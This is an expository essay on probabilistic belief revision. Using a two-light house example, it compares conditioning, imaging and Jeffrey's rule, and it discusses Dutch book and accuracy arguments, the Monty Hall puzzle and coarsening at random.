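# Revising a probability distribution over possible worlds on learning a sentence

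## Belief states, worlds and the problem of revision

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. The agent may be a person or a computer program, as long as it has beliefs and can learn a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) dates the field as a separate subject to the mid-1980s and traces it to two traditions. Computer scientists needed procedures for updating databases, and philosophers were looking for conditions on rational changes of opinion.

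Much of that work treats belief as all or nothing. But people believe some things more strongly than others, and Bayesian epistemologists represent these strengths by probabilities. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, state the basic problem in a form that covers both approaches: given an agent's state of belief and a new sentence, what should the state be once the agent has accepted the sentence? When the state is a probability distribution, the literature offers several answers, which disagree even on very small examples. Rens and Meyer (2018), in *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging*, remark that researchers do not yet agree on what belief change means in a probabilistic setting.

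### Worlds and their probabilities

Suppose a house has two lights, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. Let q stand for "the kitchen light is on" and r for "the hall light is on". These are the basic sentences of a small language, and every other sentence is built from them with "not", "and" and "or". A possible world is an assignment of true or false to every basic sentence. We can name each world with two digits, the first for the kitchen and the second for the hall, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The four worlds are then 11, 10, 01 and 00. In general, n basic sentences give 2<sup>n</sup> worlds, so ten lights give 1,024 worlds and thirty give more than a billion.

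A world in this sense specifies only what the language can express. World 10 specifies that the kitchen light is on and the hall light is off, but not who flipped the switch, because the language has no words for that. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds count as the same information. "The lights are not both on" and "at least one light is off" are both true in 10, 01 and 00 and false in 11, so a rule that works on worlds treats them alike.

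The agent does not know which world is the actual one. Its belief state, written B, is a probability distribution over the worlds: a number for each world, measuring how strongly the agent believes that this world is the actual one. In the example these numbers are

B(11) = 0.4, B(10) = 0.3, B(01) = 0.2, B(00) = 0.1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives three conditions that make such an assignment a probability distribution in the finite case. No world gets a negative number, the numbers for all the worlds sum to 1, and the probability of a sentence A, written B(A), is the total for the worlds where A is true, called A-worlds. The kitchen light is on in 11 and 10, so B(q) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The hall light is on in 11 and 01, so B(r) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The sentence "the lights are not both on" has probability 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.

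One more quantity is needed. The conditional probability of A given E is the share of E's probability that lies in worlds where A is true as well:

B(A | E) = B(A and E) / B(E), provided that B(E) is greater than zero.

The probability that the hall light is on given that the kitchen light is on is therefore 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. This number describes the belief state the agent has now. It measures how strongly the agent believes in the hall light on the supposition that the kitchen light is on, whether or not any news about the kitchen ever arrives. That the agent should adopt this number as its new belief when the news does arrive is a further claim, and some of the rules for revision reject it. (Philosophers also dispute whether the formula defines conditional belief or is a norm that conditional beliefs ought to obey. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

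### What the evidence leaves open

Now the agent learns that the lights are not both on. Its belief state before learning this is its prior, and its belief state afterwards is its posterior. The problem of revision is to determine what the posterior should be.

It seems reasonable to require that the posterior be a probability distribution and that it give the new sentence probability 1. Belief revision theorists call the second requirement success. It can be questioned, since an agent might reasonably refuse to believe a sufficiently outlandish report, and uncertain evidence calls for a weaker version. For now, we assume that the agent trusts the new information completely. Rens, Meyer and colleagues make the same assumption in *Probabilistic Belief Revision via Similarity of Worlds*, where observations are certain and override any earlier beliefs that conflict with them.

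World 11 contradicts the evidence, so success requires its probability to fall from 0.4 to 0. The probabilities of 10, 01 and 00 must then sum to 1, but any three non-negative numbers that do so are allowed. There are infinitely many such triples, and some are absurd. For example, an agent who hears that the lights are not both on could become certain that the whole house is dark and still satisfy success and every axiom of probability.

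So a rule of revision needs something else. Nearly everyone in the field uses the idea that an agent who accepts new information should keep its belief state as close as possible to what it was. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) call this the principle of minimal change in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* The agent who jumps to a dark house has clearly changed its beliefs more than the new information required. But the principle selects a posterior only once we define a small change, and there is more than one reasonable definition.

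### Changing as little as possible

One reading concerns the ratios between the worlds' probabilities. Before the news, the agent thought 10 one and a half times as likely as 01 and three times as likely as 00. All three worlds are compatible with the news, which by itself gives no reason to favour one over another, so the agent might keep those ratios and scale the probabilities up to total 1. This rule, called conditioning, divides each of the three probabilities by their sum, 0.6.

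On another reading, the agent could move the probability of a ruled-out world to the remaining worlds most like it and leave everything else alone. The philosopher David Lewis introduced this method, called imaging, in 1976. The agent had put 0.4 on world 11, where both lights are on. Worlds 10 and 01 each differ from 11 in one light, while 00 differs in two, so if 11 is ruled out and its probability is split evenly, 10 and 01 gain 0.2 each and 00 gains nothing.

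On a third reading, the agent compares whole distributions and adopts the one nearest to the current distribution that satisfies the evidence. If distance is measured by the sum of the squared changes in each world's probability, the nearest distribution shares the 0.4 equally, so each surviving world gains about 0.133. In *Imaging Uncertainty*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) describe a rule with this effect, due to Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew.

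| World | Prior | Ratios kept | Probability moved to the most similar worlds | Smallest squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.233 |

The readings give substantially different probabilities that the house is dark. Keeping the ratios raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.167, imaging leaves it at 0.1, and the squared measure raises it to 0.233.

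Each posterior is the smallest change by a different standard. Equal shares (the last column) has the smallest sum of squared changes, at 0.213, against 0.222 for conditioning and 0.240 for imaging. If we instead multiply the probability moved by the number of lights on which the old and new worlds differ, imaging is smallest at 0.4, against 0.467 for conditioning and 0.533 for equal shares. Only conditioning preserves the three-to-two ratio between 10 and 01. Lewis had already observed that conditioning and imaging are each minimal in its own sense, and Eva and Hartmann repeat the point.

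Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, describe the contrast between conditioning and imaging as one between global and local minimality. On their account, conditioning returns the distribution most similar to the old one as a whole, whereas imaging makes the smallest possible move world by world. This distinction helps, but global measures differ, and one of them, the squared measure, does not lead to conditioning. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, instead consider the set of sentences the agent believes, meaning those whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, and ask for as few changes to that set as the new information allows.

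Less change may not always be better. Baccini and colleagues study agents who rank worlds by plausibility instead of assigning them probabilities. The most conservative method for such an agent is to move the most plausible worlds in which the news is true to the front of the ranking and leave the rest in order. They give a three-world case in which this method fails, which can be restated using the lights. Suppose the actual world is 10, 01 or 11, and the agent can only notice lights that are on. If only the kitchen light is on, the agent will only ever see "kitchen on", so it can settle on 10 only if it ranked 10 ahead of 11 from the start. Likewise, it can settle on 01 only if it ranked 01 ahead of 11. But if both lights are on, an agent with that ranking moves 10 to the front when it sees "kitchen on" and 01 to the front when it sees "hall on", so 11, the true world, never reaches the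 front. A cruder agent that rules out every world that contradicts an observation has only 11 left after seeing each light once.

Baccini and colleagues prove that, with finitely many worlds, the conservative method can find the truth if the agent can also observe that a light is off. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that minimal change is good, because an agent can keep so much of its old opinion that it never learns what it could have learned from the evidence.

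### Distance between worlds and distance between distributions

Rens and colleagues distinguish methods of belief change that rely on distance or similarity between worlds from those that rely on distance or similarity between probability distributions over worlds. In this literature, words like "close" and "similar" are used for both, so the two are easy to confuse.

A distance between worlds measures how much two possible states of the house differ. The usual choice is the Hamming distance, which counts the basic sentences that are true in one world and false in the other. It is 1 between 11 and 10, and 2 between 11 and 00. Rens and colleagues list four conditions that such a measure should meet: it is never negative, every world is at distance zero from itself, the distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third world is never shorter than going directly. One may also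 require the distance between two different worlds to be greater than zero. The distance does not depend on probabilities, so two agents with different opinions about the lights can still agree on which worlds are similar.

A distance between distributions compares two states of opinion, such as the prior column of the table and one of the posterior columns. The sum of squared changes is one such measure. It does not depend on what the worlds are like, so relabeling the four worlds in the same way in both columns leaves the total unchanged. The broader term "divergence" also covers asymmetric measures, including some of the most useful ones, which give one number from prior to posterior and another from posterior to prior.

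Choosing a kind of distance does not determine the posterior either. If the agent adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares, all three posteriors in the table score 0.8, and so does every other posterior that takes nothing away from 10, 01 or 00. Distance between worlds also leaves ties. Hamming distance puts 10 and 01 equally close to 11, so the even split used above is an extra decision.

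### Belief sets and changing worlds

A belief set is the collection of sentences that an agent accepts outright, together with all their logical consequences. Delgrande and colleagues point out that many different probability distributions can go with the same belief set. Conditions on rational changes to belief sets (the best known are the AGM postulates of 1985) therefore do not by themselves fix any probabilities.

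An agent revises its beliefs, in the strict sense, when it learns something about a world that has not changed, and updates them when it learns that the world has changed. "The lights are not both on" can mean that they were not both on all along, or that somebody has just flipped a switch. The running example uses the first reading.

### Questions for every rule

Since each rule is minimal by some standard, minimality cannot decide between them, and the comparison has to turn on more particular questions.

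Conditioning is undefined when an agent learns a sentence to which it had given probability zero, because conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the evidence. Imaging still works in this case, which Rens and colleagues count among its main benefits.

Revision rules differ in what the user must supply. Conditioning needs only the prior and the sentence. Imaging also needs a judgement about which worlds resemble which, and a nearest-distribution rule needs a choice of divergence. These extra inputs can determine the result, but they are easy to overlook in a worked example, where somebody has already chosen them. If the user had decided that 00 resembles 11 more than the other two worlds do (say, because one master switch controls both lights), imaging would have moved the whole 0.4 to 00 and raised its probability to 0.5.

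Revision rules differ in what they preserve. In the table, conditioning kept the ratios between the surviving worlds, and imaging kept the probability of darkness. No posterior could keep both, because with 00 at 0.1 and the ratios intact, 10 would stay at 0.3 and 01 at 0.2, leaving 0.4 unassigned.

An agent who conditions on "the lights are not both on" and then on "the kitchen light is on" becomes certain of world 10, and the reverse order gives the same result. Under other rules, the order may affect the result. Repeated evidence is also harder to handle when it is uncertain, because two people who report the same thing may have looked separately, or one may only be repeating the other.

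## Bayesian conditioning and the choice of what to condition on

To condition on a sentence A, an agent gives probability zero to every world where A is false and divides the probability of every A-world by B(A). If B<sub>A</sub> is the resulting belief state, then for each world w

B<sub>A</sub>(w) = B(w) / B(A) if A is true in w, and B<sub>A</sub>(w) = 0 if A is false in w,

provided that B(A) is greater than zero. Adding up the worlds where some other sentence C is true gives B<sub>A</sub>(C) = B(A and C) / B(A), which is the old conditional probability B(C | A).

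In the house with two lights, conditioning on "the lights are not both on" gives the worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 the probabilities 0, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. The probability that the kitchen light is on falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the probability that the hall light is on falls from 0.6 to 0.333.

### Two conditions that fix the rule

The rule follows from two conditions. The posterior must give A probability 1, and it must preserve the ratios among the probabilities of the A-worlds. The second condition means that every A-world w has posterior k × B(w), with the same number k for each. The first means that these posteriors sum to 1, so k × B(A) = 1 and k = 1 / B(A). In the example, k is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

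The first condition is the success requirement, so the second is the substantive one. It assumes that the evidence by itself favours no A-world over another. Anyone who accepts the first condition but rejects conditioning must accept that learning A can change the odds between two worlds where A is true. In the example, imaging changes the odds of world 10 to world 01 from 3:2 to 5:4.

Conditioning on one sentence and then on another gives the same result in either order. Conditioning on A gives each remaining world w the probability B(w) / B(A), and gives D the probability B(A and D) / B(A). Conditioning on D then divides the first by the second, so each world that still remains has probability B(w) / B(A and D), which doesn't depend on the order of A and D. Suppose the agent learns that the lights are not both on and then that at least one is on. The probabilities of 10 and 01 go from 0.3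 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.333, and then to 0.6 and 0.4. In the other order, they go to 0.333 and 0.222, and then to 0.6 and 0.4.

Conditioning on A a second time has no effect, since A already has probability 1 and dividing by 1 changes nothing. A second witness often adds information, but "a second witness reports that the lights are not both on" is a different sentence from "the lights are not both on", and an agent who was unsure of the first witness can condition on the report separately.

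### From conditional belief to later belief

B(C | A) describes only what the agent believes now, so this arithmetic does not imply that anyone ought to condition. The philosopher Ian Hacking drew attention to this gap in 1967. He called the further claim that belief in C after learning A should equal today's B(C | A) the "dynamic assumption" of Bayesian theory.

The familiar betting argument for the axioms of probability shows that an agent whose betting prices violate the axioms, or the formula for conditional probability, will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But all those prices are quoted at a single moment. As *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) points out, they put no constraint on the prices the agent will quote later. The argument therefore does not show that the agent must revise its probabilities by conditioning.

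Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, distinguishes three versions of the conditioning norm. The first concerns what an agent actually does on receiving evidence, the second what the agent plans to do for each piece of evidence that might arrive, and the third what the agent is disposed to do. An agent can have an excellent plan and not follow it, or condition by luck without a plan. The best-known arguments for conditioning are primarily about plans and dispositions.

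### A sure loss for other announced rules

Paul Teller gave the first published betting argument for conditioning in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis, according to *Dutch book arguments and consistency*. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every possible case.) The argument has four premises:

1. An agent who gives a sentence probability p will buy or sell, for p times the prize, a ticket that pays the prize if the sentence is true.
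2. The worth of several tickets together is the sum of what they are worth separately.
3. The agent knows that it will learn exactly one sentence from a certain partition, and has announced which belief state it will adopt in each case.
4. It is irrational to hold beliefs and a rule that together approve a series of trades sure to lose.

Suppose the agent is about to learn whether both lights are on. It has announced that if they are not both on, it will update by imaging, which gives "the hall light is on" probability 0.4. Its current probability for that sentence, conditional on the lights not both being on, is 0.333. A bookmaker who knows only the prior and the announced rule can proceed as follows.

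Before the news, the bookmaker buys two tickets from the agent. One pays €30 if only the hall light is on, and costs 0.2 × €30 = €6. The other pays €12 if both lights are on, and costs 0.4 × €12 = €4.80. The agent now holds €10.80. If both lights are on, the agent pays out €12 and loses €1.20. If they are not both on, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket that pays €30 if the hall light is on. At the agent's new probability this costs €12, so the agent is again down €1.20. That loss is fixed, because if the hall light is on, the agent owes €30 on the first ticket and collects €30 on the last, and if it is off, neither ticket pays.

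The loss is the prize times the probability of the evidence times the gap between the announced and conditional probabilities, or 30 × 0.6 × 0.067 = 1.20. If the announced probability is too low instead of too high, the bookmaker reverses every trade, so only a rule that leaves no gap avoids a guaranteed loss. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) also gives the converse theorem, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to an agent who has announced conditioning as their rule.

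The argument depends heavily on the third premise. The bookmaker had to choose the first two trades before the news, and could do so only by knowing what the agent would do after it. If the agent had unexpectedly settled on 0.3 for the hall light, the last ticket would have cost €9, and the agent would have come out €1.80 ahead whenever the lights were not both on. Bas van Fraassen drew the general conclusion, and *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* repeats it, that an agent can avoid the trap by announcing no rule. So the argument counts against adopting a rule other than conditioning, but not against waiting for the evidence and then forming an opinion.

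A further worry is that arguments from bets spread over time also support an implausible principle, Reflection. Under this principle, an agent's present degree of belief in A, on the supposition that tomorrow's degree of belief in A will be x, should be x. But someone who expects to be drunk tonight, and to be very confident then of driving home safely, should not adopt that confidence now. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test meant to keep the argument for conditioning and discard the one for Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects this test as setting the standard of coherence too high. If that is right, a sure loss over time does not by itself prove irrationality, and premise 4 needs a separate defence.

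### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, ask, without appealing to money, which plan an agent should expect to produce the most accurate beliefs. Their argument needs a measure of inaccuracy, and a standard one is the Brier score. For the four worlds here, it is the sum of the squared differences between each world's probability and its truth value (1 for the actual world, 0 for the others), so a lower score means more accurate beliefs. If the actual world is 10, the posterior from conditioning scores (1 − 0.5)² + 0.333² + 0.167², or about 0.39.

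The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that when expected scores are calculated using a given probability distribution, that distribution has a better expected score than any other. An agent that uses a strictly proper measure therefore has no reason to swap its beliefs for others before any evidence comes in.

Suppose a plan specifies which posterior to adopt on learning whether the lights are both on. It leads to the same posterior, p, in all the worlds where A is true. Those worlds contribute the sum of B(w) times the score of p in w to the expected inaccuracy, which equals B(A) times the expected score of p under B( · | A). By strict propriety, this is smallest when p is B( · | A). The same reasoning applies separately to every other sentence in the partition, so the plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy is to condition.

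In the example, conditioning has an expected Brier score of 0.3667 under the agent's own prior, while imaging and equal shares both score 0.3720. If both lights are on, all three plans make the agent certain of the truth and score zero. The differences in expected score are small because the posteriors are close, but the theorem guarantees that any difference favors conditioning, for every prior and every strictly proper measure.

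Letting the prior judge the plans is somewhat circular. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask why the prior's expectations should settle the matter. They add that some decision theorists reject maximizing expected value because they think a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. And choosing an option with a poor expected value is not inconsistent, since it may still turn out well.

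The theorem alone also does not establish what the agent should do after the evidence arrives. Pettigrew and Briggs consider two ways to extend it. One adds the principle that it is irrational to drop a plan that allowed for everything that has happened. In the other, the agent keeps evaluating plans by the old prior after learning the evidence. But the agent then knows something the prior does not take into account, so it is unclear why the agent should still use it to evaluate plans.

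### Dominance

Pettigrew and Briggs argue for conditioning without assuming any particular prior. They pair a prior with a plan for updating it, and define the pair's inaccuracy in a world as the prior's inaccuracy there plus the inaccuracy of the posterior that the plan yields there. They prove that for every pair whose plan is not conditioning, some pair whose plan is conditioning is less inaccurate in every world.

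One pair that beats the original prior with the plan to use imaging is the prior 0.405, 0.298, 0.223 and 0.074 with the plan to condition. Learning that the lights are not both on then changes these probabilities to 0, 0.501, 0.375 and 0.124.

| Actual world | Original prior, then imaging | New prior, then conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 1.120 | 1.117 |
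| 01 (hall only) | 1.520 | 1.519 |
| 00 (both off) | 2.320 | 2.318 |

The improvement is tiny, but the agent can know in advance that it will occur. This is why Pettigrew and Briggs say that an agent who doesn't plan to condition is being inconsistent, not just making a bad bet.

The better pair has a different prior, though. If the agent keeps its old prior and switches to conditioning, its total in world 01 is 1.622, worse than the 1.520 it gets with imaging. So dominance supports the requirement that prior and plan fit each other, but it does not determine which of the two an agent who already has a given prior should change. Pettigrew and Briggs give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them in the afternoon at a small loss. Never buying the tickets would have been cheaper, but selling them may still be perfectly sensible. By the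 same reasoning, they accept that an agent who has changed its mind between the two times may rationally adopt probabilities other than its old conditional ones.

Part of their theorem was also false as stated. It said that no pair with a conditioning plan is ever dominated, even weakly, where a weakly dominated pair is no better than its rival in any world and worse in some. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample with three worlds. The agent gives the first world probability zero, and plans to become certain of the second world on learning that the first is actual. This absurd plan counts as a conditioning plan because conditioning doesn't constrain the response to evidence of probability zero, but a plan to believe the evidence does better. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring every planned posterior to give probability 1 to the sentence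 learned, even if its prior probability was zero.

Another usual premise of these arguments is that a plan specifies just one posterior for each piece of evidence. Pettigrew (2019) tests this premise with the example of a meteorologist who wants to know where a hurricane has hit. Her probabilities are 60% for Panama City, 20% for Pensacola, 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi, and she is about to hear whether it hit Florida, where the first two towns are. If it did, conditioning gives Panama City 75% and Pensacola 25%. But she might adopt a rule that permits either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, with matching options for the other two towns. Her prior is an average of the posteriors this rule permits. Pettigrew finds that one of the four main arguments cannot exclude such rules without assuming that a rule must specify a single posterior. The other three can be extended to cover such rules in two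 ways, only one of which excludes them. This is awkward for Bayesians who are permissive about priors, since they need a reason to be so strict about updating.

### When the possible evidence overlaps

All the calculations above assumed that the agent would learn whichever of two sentences was true, "the lights are both on" or "the lights are not both on". Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that evidence is often not like this. Someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it can be raining there without the listener learning it, because the radio may not mention it. The possible pieces of information may also overlap. The listener might learn that it is raining in Singapore, or that it is raining there and a flight is late, and the second implies the first.

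Schoenfield argues that the same problem arises if we say the listener learns a sentence about the broadcast, or about an experience of hearing it. The radio may produce only static, and people fail to notice features of their own experience, such as a reporter's accent or a pause between two words.

The sentences "I learned P", "I learned Q" and so on form a partition if each means that this was all the agent learned. The expected-accuracy proof then applies to them, and its general conclusion is that an agent should plan to condition on "I learned P" if it learns P. This gives the same result as conditioning on P when the agent is certain that it will learn P if and only if P is true. Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, had already argued that the weight of a piece of evidence depends on how it was provided.

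Schoenfield's result doesn't affect ordinary cases, such as Pettigrew's examples of reading a digital scale and asking an expert a yes-or-no question, where the possible answers form a partition. A related assumption, that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true, also seems unnecessary. Pettigrew (2020) generalizes a betting argument by Michael Rescorla that does without it, and extends the dominance argument in the same way. But Schoenfield's result does mean that a user of the rule has to work out which sentence to condition on, because the content of the message no longer makes it obvious.

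### Monty Hall

The best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability for each, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers the contestant door 2 instead. The puzzle is whether the contestant should switch.

If the contestant conditions on "the car is not behind door 3", the calculation uses three worlds, one for each position of the car. Conditioning rules out the world with the car behind door 3. The other two remain equally likely, so doors 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2 and the contestant has no reason to switch.

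But the contestant has also learned that the host opened door 3, which he was more likely to do in one of the remaining cases than in the other. Suppose the host always opens a door that hides a goat and that the contestant did not pick, and flips a fair coin when two doors qualify. A world must now specify both where the car is and which door the host opens.

| Position of the car | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
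|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

"The host opened door 3" has probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. Conditioning on it gives door 1 probability (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 and door 2 probability 2/3, so the contestant should switch.

Both calculations apply the same rule correctly, but they condition on different sentences, and the first language could not express the second sentence. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise explains such cases as conditioning in a space that cannot represent how the information is selected.

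The host's habits matter even though he always tells the truth. If he opens door 3 with probability h when the car is behind door 1, then after he opens it door 1 has probability h / (1 + h). This is 1/3 if he decides by tossing a fair coin, 1/2 if he opens door 3 whenever he can, and 0 if he opens it only when he must. Switching never lowers the chance of winning, whatever h is. If the host instead does not know where the car is, tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3, then doors 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2, as in the simple calculation.

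### When the simple calculation is right

A criterion from statistics called coarsening at random separates these cases. Imagine that nature first selects a world, and that some process then selects a true sentence to reveal to the agent. The process satisfies the condition if, for each sentence A that it might reveal,

P(the agent learns A | w) is the same for every A-world w that has positive probability.

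When the agent conditions on the fact that it learned A, the new probability of each A-world is proportional to B(w) × P(the agent learns A | w). If the second factor is the same in every A-world, it cancels, and the ratios among the A-worlds stay as they were, as conditioning on A requires. If it varies, the ratios should change. The coin-tossing host, who does not know where the car is, reveals "not behind door 3" with probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The knowing host reveals it with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1 and probability 1 if it is behind door 2.

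The running example has the same ambiguity, because the right update depends on why the neighbour says that the lights are not both on. If the neighbour is answering the question "Are both lights on?", the answer is no in 10, 01 and 00, so the agent should condition on "the lights are not both on" and give the dark house 0.167. If the neighbour instead volunteers the report, and would have said "the house is dark" if both lights were off, the agent would never have heard "the lights are not both on" in world 00. Conditioning on hearing it then gives 0.6 to kitchen only, 0.4 to hall only and nothing to the dark house.

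In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern prove that coarsening at random holds whatever the probabilities are if and only if no two of the sentences the agent might learn can be true together. An agent who knows that it will learn the true sentence from a partition can therefore condition on that sentence itself.

The condition can hold for some sets of overlapping sentences, but for many it cannot. Grünwald and Halpern show that if there are just two possible messages, each with positive probability, the condition fails for at least one of them unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. In Monty Hall, where the contestant has picked door 1, the messages are "not behind door 3" and "not behind door 2", and both are true if the car is behind door 1. When the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, so the condition for the first message requires that he also always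 open door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The condition for the second message requires that he always open door 2 in that case. He cannot do both, so the simple calculation is wrong for at least one of the doors he might open, whatever his habits are.

The condition can hold with overlapping messages. It holds when the agent has several sensors, each of which reports the true sentence from its own partition, and something unrelated to the state of the world determines which sensor is working. The coin-tossing host is an example, since the coin toss determines whether the question is "is the car behind door 2?" or "is it behind door 3?", regardless of where the car is. Missing data in statistics sometimes have this structure too, so the condition is useful there even though it is so demanding.

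An agent cannot in general discover from the messages alone whether coarsening at random holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins that any message frequencies are compatible with the condition. They add that compatibility may require giving probability zero to worlds the agent had thought possible. The user therefore has to judge on other grounds whether the source satisfies the condition.

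The richer set of worlds can be hard to use. Grünwald and Halpern note that the agent may not know how probable each message was in each world, or even what the possible messages were, and may realize only after a message has arrived that the question matters. Even the simple set can be unmanageable, since 100 people who may or may not have a disease give 2<sup>100</sup> worlds before the way the information is selected is taken into account. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for an agent who does not know the selecting process. In cases like these, the prior has to cover the source of the sentence as well as its subject, so conditioning's advantage of needing only a prior and a sentence is smaller than it seems.

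### Evidence with probability zero

Conditioning on A is undefined when B(A) = 0, even if the agent has a complete model of the source. Conditioning itself produces such cases. Once the agent has conditioned on "the lights are not both on", world 11 has probability zero, and no later conditioning can raise it. If the agent then looks through the window and sees both lights on, it cannot update on this by conditioning.

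The arguments for conditioning do not determine how to respond to evidence of probability zero. The bookmaker's profit was proportional to B(A), so it is now zero, and the agent's plan for such evidence does not affect its expected inaccuracy. Nielsen's extra requirement makes the agent believe the evidence, but when several worlds are compatible with that evidence, it does not determine how to divide the probability among them. The prior gives each of those worlds probability zero, so it contains no ratios to preserve, and any rule that divides the probability must use something besides the prior.

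## Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Conditioning requires the agent to become certain of a sentence, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that experience often provides no such sentence. In the best-known example from his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), someone looks at a cloth by candlelight. Beforehand, the observer gives probability 0.3 to the cloth being green, 0.3 to blue and 0.4 to violet. The cloth looks green, but in that light it might be blue or even violet, so the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The observer has learned something without becoming certain of any colour. "The cloth looked greenish" may now be certain, but it leaves out too much to determine the new probabilities, because it fits many different glimpses that would justify different numbers.

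In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey adds an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, but has little idea which. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound justify this change, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence, and would not recognize the immensely long sentence describing them if someone else wrote it. Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in this. People recognize friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods in much the same way.

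### From rigidity to the rule

Jeffrey's rule starts from a partition, such as green, blue and violet, and a new probability for each sentence in it. These sentences are the cells of the partition. If the cells are E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub>, each with positive prior probability, and B′ is the new belief state, then for every sentence A

B′(A) = B(A | E<sub>1</sub>) × B′(E<sub>1</sub>) + … + B(A | E<sub>n</sub>) × B′(E<sub>n</sub>).

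Equivalently, the new probability of a world w in cell E is

B′(w) = B(w) × B′(E) / B(E).

The rule multiplies the probability of every world in a cell by the same factor, so the worlds keep their proportions. Suppose the observer gives a shop a 0.4 probability of selling the cloth tomorrow if it is green or blue, and 0.8 if it is violet. Before the glimpse, the probability of a sale is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42.

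The derivation takes two steps. Every probability distribution obeys the law of total probability, so the new belief state must satisfy

B′(A) = B′(A | E<sub>1</sub>) × B′(E<sub>1</sub>) + … + B′(A | E<sub>n</sub>) × B′(E<sub>n</sub>).

Rigidity is the condition that B′(A | E<sub>i</sub>) = B(A | E<sub>i</sub>) for every sentence A and every cell E<sub>i</sub>. Replacing the new conditional probabilities with the old ones in the law of total probability gives Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, the rule implies rigidity for every cell where B′(E<sub>i</sub>) is not zero. Under the rule, B′(A and E<sub>i</sub>) = B(A | E<sub>i</sub>) × B′(E<sub>i</sub>), and dividing both sides by B′(E<sub>i</sub>) gives B′(A | E<sub>i</sub>) = B(A | E<sub>i</sub>).

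So anyone who accepts rigidity for a particular experience must also accept the rule or violate the axioms of probability. Jeffrey thinks the rule needs no other justification. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues instead that because the rule follows from the probability calculus, it becomes a norm for changing beliefs only when someone explains how an experience determines the partition and the new probabilities.

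In the house with two lights, suppose the agent does not entirely trust the neighbour's report, and raises the probability of "the lights are not both on" from 0.6 to 0.9 instead of to 1. The partition is "both on" and "not both on".

| World | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
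| 00 (both off) | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.167 |

The rule multiplies the probability of each of the last three worlds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and the probability of world 11 by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The probability that the kitchen light is on falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and the probability that the hall light is on falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

If the new probability of "not both on" were 1, the two factors would be 1 / 0.6 and 0, and the result would be the last column. Conditioning is therefore the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one cell receives probability 1. When the new probability is below 1, the success requirement holds only in a weaker form, in which the evidence ends up with whatever probability the experience gave it. But if the agent later looks through the window and sees both lights on, it can condition on that, because world 11 has probability 0.1 rather than 0. Like conditioning, the rule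 cannot raise a cell's probability from zero.

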